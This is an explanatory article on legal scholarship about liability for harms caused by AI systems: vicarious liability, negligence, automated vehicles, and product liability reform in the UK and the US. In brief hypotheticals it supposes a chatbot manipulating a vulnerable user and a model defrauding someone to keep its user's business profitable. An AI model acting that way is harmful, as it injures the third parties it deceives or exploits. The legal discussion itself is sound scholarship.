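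Moral responsibility can differ. The operator could not have sent a signal without a connection, so does not deserve blame for failing to send one. But the operator might deserve blame if they could have warned the other crew and did not.

The method clarifies disagreements but does not settle them. By assuming that all six actors had legal duties, Porter and colleagues skip a question that lawyers in a real case might spend months on. The framework also has trouble with vicarious liability, Morgan's own subject, because it treats a legal duty as necessary for liability, yet an employer can be vicariously liable without having broken any duty of its own. The authors mention vicarious liability in the text but leave it out of the diagrams, where the only form of civil liability they set out in detail is negligence.

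### Doctors as "liability sinks"

The diagrams are also meant to show when the person nearest the accident is taking the blame for everyone else. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Nobody else was criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber.

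Lawton, Morgan and eight colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in the *Future Healthcare Journal* in 2024, warning that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. If a doctor follows a bad recommendation, the patient may find it easiest to sue the doctor, who then absorbs the liability for a faulty system. In *Mind the Gaps*, by contrast, the patient has no claim because the doctor acted reasonably. The same recommendation could lead to either outcome, depending on whether a court thinks the doctor should have questioned it. An employed doctor has some protection because the hospital is vicariously liable too, but this doesn't shift the cost to the company that made the system.

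Morgan also co-authored a 2024 conference paper, led by Muhammad Hussain, that turned models of how clinicians and AI might work together into working prototypes. In 2025 Lawton, Porter, Habli, Morgan and others published a white paper, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*. According to Porter and colleagues, it recommends that health organisations use only AI tools that present information, and avoid those that make direct recommendations, until product liability for AI has been revised. This would protect doctors but delay systems such as AI Clinician, whose whole purpose is to recommend doses. If such a system did save lives, some patients would die because of the delay.

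### What counts as safety

Two preprints from 2025 are mainly for safety engineers. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues note that regulation increasingly requires these engineers to show that they are using AI responsibly. They think the discipline lacks both clear concepts and a method for doing so, and they draw on philosophical models of responsibility. Morgan and Al-Qaddoumi are again the two lawyers among the authors.

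In *Risk of What?* (2025), Fearnley, Cairns and eight colleagues, including Morgan, ask which harms AI safety should cover. Engineers have traditionally tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and research institutes now want safety to include systemic harms, such as discrimination and damage to democracy. Morgan and his co-authors would add psychological harm but leave out systemic harm. They argue that existing methods of assessing risk could not cope with a category as broad as systemic harm, whereas researchers have become better at identifying and analysing psychological risks. The regulation of social media also offers a precedent for including psychological harm.

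On this view, a chatbot that manipulates a vulnerable user is unsafe. Software that leads judges to discriminate is unethical, but it is a safety problem only if it also causes physical or psychological harm. This keeps the engineers' task manageable, but it also means that somebody else has to deal with systemic harms and that a company could truthfully call a discriminatory system safe.

Morgan also co-wrote INSYTE, a framework for classifying AI systems from traditional software to agents, which was in press in 2025. Its sixteen authors include Porter, the first author, and Ernest Lim, with whom Morgan edited a book on AI and private law.

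### Grants and SAINTS

Morgan is not the first author of any of these joint papers, and Habli or Porter leads the three grants listed on his current University of York profile. The work has depended heavily on two funders. The Lloyd's Register Foundation and York ran the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which helped pay for *Mind the Gaps* and the 2022 comment. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, supported *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, *Risk of What?* and the same 2022 comment through a project on responsibility for trustworthy autonomous systems. Morgan's profile also lists the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, among the funders of his projects.

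The largest project is the £8 million UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS). The profile lists a studentship grant under Habli that runs from January 2024 to September 2032 and appears to fund the centre. The other investigators include McDermid, the philosopher Tom Stoneham, the sociologist Jenn Chubb and Cynthia Iglesias Urrutia from health sciences.

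As its Law Lead, Morgan coordinates the law supervisors and leads the legal training. In the 2024 interview he advised the students not to be afraid to change their minds, because their first-year instincts would evolve as they read more. He also praised a thesis he had recently examined, which proposed different forms of liability for AI systems with different qualities.

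## Two edited books and a proposal for AI liability, from 2023

*Mind the Gaps* outlined a proposal for a statute that would make the user of an autonomous system vicariously liable for it. Morgan edited two books on AI and private law, and he developed the idea in a chapter of the second. He then applied the same reasoning to the AEV Act, under which insurers pay for accidents that automated vehicles cause.

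### The two books

*Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents* (2023) has ten chapters by lawyers from common law and civil law countries on how accident compensation can work when the "wrongdoer" is a machine. Several assess European Union proposals, and others cover a single industry, such as Simon Baughen's on crewless cargo ships. Morgan wrote the opening chapter, and Ryan Abbott, whose book *The Reasonable Robot* discusses how courts should judge the conduct of machines, wrote on torts generated by AI. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin calls the volume "an impressive guide for both scholars and legislators". Szpotakowski (2024), in *Book Reviews*, reviewed it for the *Journal of Professional Negligence*, whose book reviews Morgan edits.

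Morgan edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Ernest Lim of the National University of Singapore. It covers at least nineteen areas of law, from contract and trusts to competition, and opens with a chapter in which three computer scientists explain AI to lawyers. In their introduction, *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Lim and Morgan describe the book as the first dedicated treatment of the subject. T. T. Arvind, whom Morgan thanked in his 2012 article on vicarious liability, writes about software that drafts and manages contracts, and wants contract law to require accessible explanations of how such systems make decisions. Anselmo Reyes argues that an AI system could be an acceptable trustee.

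In 2024 Morgan was also completing a monograph for Cambridge.

### Tech-impartiality and the missing claim

Morgan's Handbook chapter, *Tort Law and AI* (2024), starts from the principle of tech-impartiality, which *Mind the Gaps* called being "tech neutral". The principle also protects victims, who should not lose rights because a business has changed how it works. Morgan accepts that the law may favour a safer machine or discourage a more dangerous one, since tort law serves partly to deter harm.

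A hypothetical example, not Morgan's own, shows how the present law falls short. A warehouse company employs a forklift driver who reverses without looking and breaks a visiting courier's leg. The driver was negligent, so the company is vicariously liable. The company then replaces the driver with an autonomous forklift, which it chooses carefully and maintains properly. The machine reverses into a second courier in the same way.

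Because the machine is only property, the second courier has the same injury but no vicarious claim. This is the liability gap.

In an earlier discussion paper, which the law firm Wiggin quotes, the Law Commission used "liability gaps" more narrowly, for cases where no person is liable for what an AI system does. Morgan's gap exists even if the courier could in theory sue the manufacturer, because that claim is a poor substitute for the lost one.

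### Why the other claims are poor substitutes

Morgan explains the difficulties with these other claims in the Handbook, and more briefly in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2025). Most of the later chapter's reasoning about self-driving vehicles also applies to a forklift.

To sue in negligence, the second courier has to find a person or company that was careless. Different companies may have built the forklift, written its software, supplied the training data and sent the updates, and perhaps none of them was careless. Proving carelessness could require experts to study logs and run simulations, which would cost more than many injury claims are worth. A manufacturer might also argue that the forklift learned to reverse badly after delivery. Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, but only if the defendant had sole control of the thing that caused it.

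The courier must also show that this kind of harm was foreseeable when the defendant was careless. Morgan thinks this may be difficult with systems that keep learning. Sandy Steel, who wrote the Handbook's chapter on causation, thinks scholars sometimes exaggerate the problem.

Product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers the forklift itself, though perhaps not a faulty update sent over the internet. The courier still has to show a defect, meaning the forklift was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. A forklift could meet that standard overall and still occasionally make a mistake that would be negligent in a driver. Courts have not settled whether unpredictable behaviour by a system that learns is a defect.

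Morgan's most practical argument is that automation removes the claim that people injured by cars usually rely on. They can already sue the designer, or the manufacturer if the brakes were faulty, but in practice they sue the driver, because careless driving is much easier to prove. Without a driver to sue, they are left with the harder claims.

According to Lim and Morgan's summary, Morgan also concludes that non-delegable duties do not fill the gap. One likely reason is that such duties are rare. Employers owe them to their staff and hospitals owe them to their patients, but the warehouse probably doesn't owe one to a visiting courier.

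### The proposed statute

Morgan considers many replacements for the lost claim. Some scholars would adapt the rules on liability for children or animals, or older rules on liability for slaves. Others would set up funds that pay victims whether or not anyone was at fault. A no-fault fund fits badly with tech-impartiality, because it would pay the second courier for an accident that even a careful driver would have had, while the first courier would have received nothing for the same accident. The fund would also do little to discourage dangerous machines unless the warehouse's contributions depended on its accident record.

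Morgan instead proposes AI statutory vicarious liability. Parliament would make those who use AI commercially liable for its harms, much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. The forklift would still be property, but the court would judge its driving as if it could be negligent. If the driving fell below the required standard, the warehouse would pay, however carefully it had chosen and maintained the machine. If the courier had stepped out too suddenly for any driver to stop, the claim would fail, as it would against a company with a human driver.

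Morgan also discusses in the chapter what standard a court should apply. The 2025 chapter mentions two possibilities, the standard of a human driver and that of a "reasonable robot". Suppose the forklift has cameras on every side and could have stopped in time, but no human driver could have. The warehouse would not be liable by the human standard, but it might be by the robot standard, and it would then face more liability than if it had kept its driver. The human standard therefore seems closer to tech-impartiality while businesses are choosing between people and machines. It is still imperfect, because machines make mistakes that people would not. A forklift that had fewer accidents than any driver could still make its owner liable for one that a driver would have avoided.

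Because the statute would be restricted to commercial settings, it would presumably not apply to a householder who bought a cleaning robot, even though a householder can be vicariously liable for a cleaner they employ. Parliament would also have to decide whether NHS hospitals and charities count as commercial users.

Two of the Handbook's contributors, Daniel Seng and Tan Cheng Han, reject treating AI systems as agents for liability purposes. They argue that the law should treat them as instruments of the people and companies behind them. Lim and Morgan's introduction notes that Morgan disagrees. Morgan has more support for his position on full legal personality. Kelvin Low and two co-authors call the comparison between AI systems and companies superficial, and warn that making AI systems legal persons could create moral hazards.

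### Insurers and automated vehicles

The AEV Act does not cover the forklift. It applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and only on roads and in other public places. The Act's rules on liability came into force in April 2021 in England, Wales and Scotland. Parliament passed them before any such vehicle was on sale in the UK, partly to encourage the public to accept the technology.

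If a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is injured, whether or not anybody was at fault. The insurer must also pay up to £1.2 million for damage to other people's property. If the vehicle has no insurance, the owner is liable. Even the person in charge of the vehicle can usually claim. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, James Goudkamp points out that the driver of an ordinary car, by contrast, is the one person who cannot benefit from the compulsory cover they have bought. His chapter follows Morgan's in the Handbook, and he thanks Morgan for commenting on a draft.

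A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. This excludes systems that may require a human to take over. In Goudkamp's hypothetical example, a fault in a car with such a system causes it to hit a pedestrian before the person monitoring it has a chance to react. The pedestrian cannot claim under the Act or sue the driver, who was not careless. Morgan agrees that the Act may cover too little.

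For people who are covered, the Act is more generous than the ordinary law. Someone hit by a self-driving car can recover even if the car drove perfectly, whereas ordinarily the driver must have been careless. This difference is smaller than it looks, because courts already demand more of drivers than most can manage, and hold even learners to the standard of a competent motorist. A bystander who suffers psychiatric harm from seeing a stranger die normally has no claim against the driver, but apparently would have one under the Act.

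Goudkamp and Morgan both think Parliament did not notice it was doing this, but they object to different things. Goudkamp thinks it is unfair to treat victims differently when the kind of car that hits them is a matter of luck. He asks why compensation should not depend instead on how badly someone is hurt. He also thinks Parliament gave too little thought to other ways of paying for accidents, such as a government fund or having people insure themselves against injury.

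Morgan sees deterrence as the main problem. Stricter liability for automated vehicles leaves their victims no worse off, but it discourages people from using the vehicles even if they are as safe as human drivers. One solution would be to judge the vehicles by the standard of human drivers, but Morgan prefers to consider making human drivers strictly liable too. This would restore equal treatment without taking anything away from victims, and courts would no longer have to call drivers negligent when they had done nothing blameworthy.

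Morgan does see a hidden advantage in the Act. Once an insurer has paid a victim, it can bring a subrogated claim against anyone who was liable to that victim, such as the manufacturer or another driver. An injured pedestrian is unlikely to sue a large technology company over a broken wrist, but an insurer can collect data on hundreds of accidents, hire experts and choose a good test case. It can also charge more to insure a model that crashes often, which makes the model harder to sell. Morgan therefore describes insurers as indirect regulators of automated vehicles.

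It is doubtful how well this would work. Some insurers will have business relationships with manufacturers, and the Act does not require vehicles to record or store crash data. Morgan is less worried about these problems, because an insurer can refuse to cover a model whose manufacturer will not cooperate. He is more concerned that the insurer has to rely on the same weak claims in negligence and product liability that the victim would have used. Goudkamp expects insurers to pursue mainly the drivers of other vehicles, because British insurers cover them. If so, British motorists will pay through their premiums for some accidents that are the fault of foreign manufacturers.

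Morgan wrote while the Automated Vehicles Bill was before Parliament, which passed it in May 2024. The new Act is a wider reform that provides for a formal authorisation process to replace the government's list, but it keeps the earlier Act's central rule, the claim against the insurer.

### The case for existing law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI systems that cause harm nobody intended. The Taskforce promotes the use of English law for new technology, with the Ministry of Justice's support, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Six barristers drafted the statement, and Ryan Abbott was among the experts they consulted. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges may well find it persuasive.

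The Taskforce accepts Morgan's starting point that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, although an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one carelessly. But it thinks English law is flexible enough to deal with AI, mainly through contract and negligence. Tom Whittaker (2026), a solicitor who was also in the expert group, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply. He stresses that the statement describes the law and does not propose reforms.

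The Taskforce also suggests ways around some problems of proof. For instance, if several parties' carelessness combined to cause an injury, a claimant may need to show only that each made a material contribution to it. This would not help a courier who could not show that anybody had been careless. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce accepts that there is generally no liability without fault outside product liability.

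The Taskforce and Morgan can therefore both be right, because existing principles may apply well to the autonomous forklift and still give the second courier less than the first. Whether that justifies a new statute depends on whether victims should be as well protected after automation as before.

The Taskforce's view on non-delegable duties does narrow Morgan's gap. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), an organisation that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing its use. In *New tech, old law part 2*, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) give the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. On this view, the family of a patient who died after AI Clinician gave bad advice might have a claim against the hospital after all. The hospital's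 liability is less clear if the developer was not careless either, because the usual rule makes an organisation liable for a contractor's negligence.

### Judging the machine or its maker

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan makes a more direct case against vicarious liability for AI. He teaches at Yale, writes about American law, and is mainly concerned with companies that develop general-purpose models. He cites Anat Lior as an example of the view he criticises.

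Ramakrishnan thinks that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, and that asking whether the model did can be a distraction. Suppose a model identifies a poisonous mushroom as safe to eat because its developer gave it a bad database. Relying on the database may have been reasonable for the model. If liability depended on the model's conduct, the careless developer would escape it. An ordinary negligence claim alongside the vicarious one would solve this, but Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability would still distort developers' choices. They might train a model to refuse suspicious requests even if checking users' identities would prevent more harm.

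He also doubts that courts could decide when a model has been negligent. They might compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but the comparison becomes circular once most doctors use the same model for diagnosis. And if an AI system that runs an entire house accidentally burns it down, there is no obvious human job to compare it with.

These objections have less force against Morgan's proposal where a business has replaced an employee with AI. The warehouse used to have a forklift driver, so a court knows roughly what competent driving looks like. The comparison will become harder as people forget how the job was done, and it may never work well for systems that do many jobs at once. Morgan's statute also targets businesses that use AI, while most of Ramakrishnan's examples involve developers.

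Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage. If a model defrauds someone to keep its user's business profitable, the victim loses money but suffers no injury or property damage. American negligence law usually gives no claim for such a loss, even if the developer was careless. Vicarious liability could provide one, because fraud by a human employee would be a tort. Ramakrishnan would still rather expand negligence. He would widen the developer's duty of care and let some cases go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model's behavior resembled a crime or plainly defied reasonable expectations of safety. He also wants regulation before release, since the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

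### Treating AI systems as products

Morgan ended his 2025 chapter by urging the UK to reform product liability, as the EU was already doing. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, published the terms of reference for such a project in December 2025 and opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes treating software and AI systems as products, even when a supplier delivers them as a download. If a claimant faced exceptional difficulty in proving a defect, the court could presume one unless the defendant showed otherwise. The existing defences would remain, with changes to suit digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year.

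These changes would deal with several of Morgan's complaints. The second courier could sue over a faulty update and might not have to explain exactly what went wrong inside the forklift. Insurers that had paid victims under the AEV Act would also have stronger claims against manufacturers.

But the courier would still have to show that the forklift was defective. If it was as safe as people were entitled to expect but made a mistake, neither its manufacturer nor the warehouse would have to pay, whereas the warehouse would have had to pay if a driver had made the same mistake. Morgan made a similar point about the EU's reforms while they were still proposals, writing that they "do not address the liability gap".
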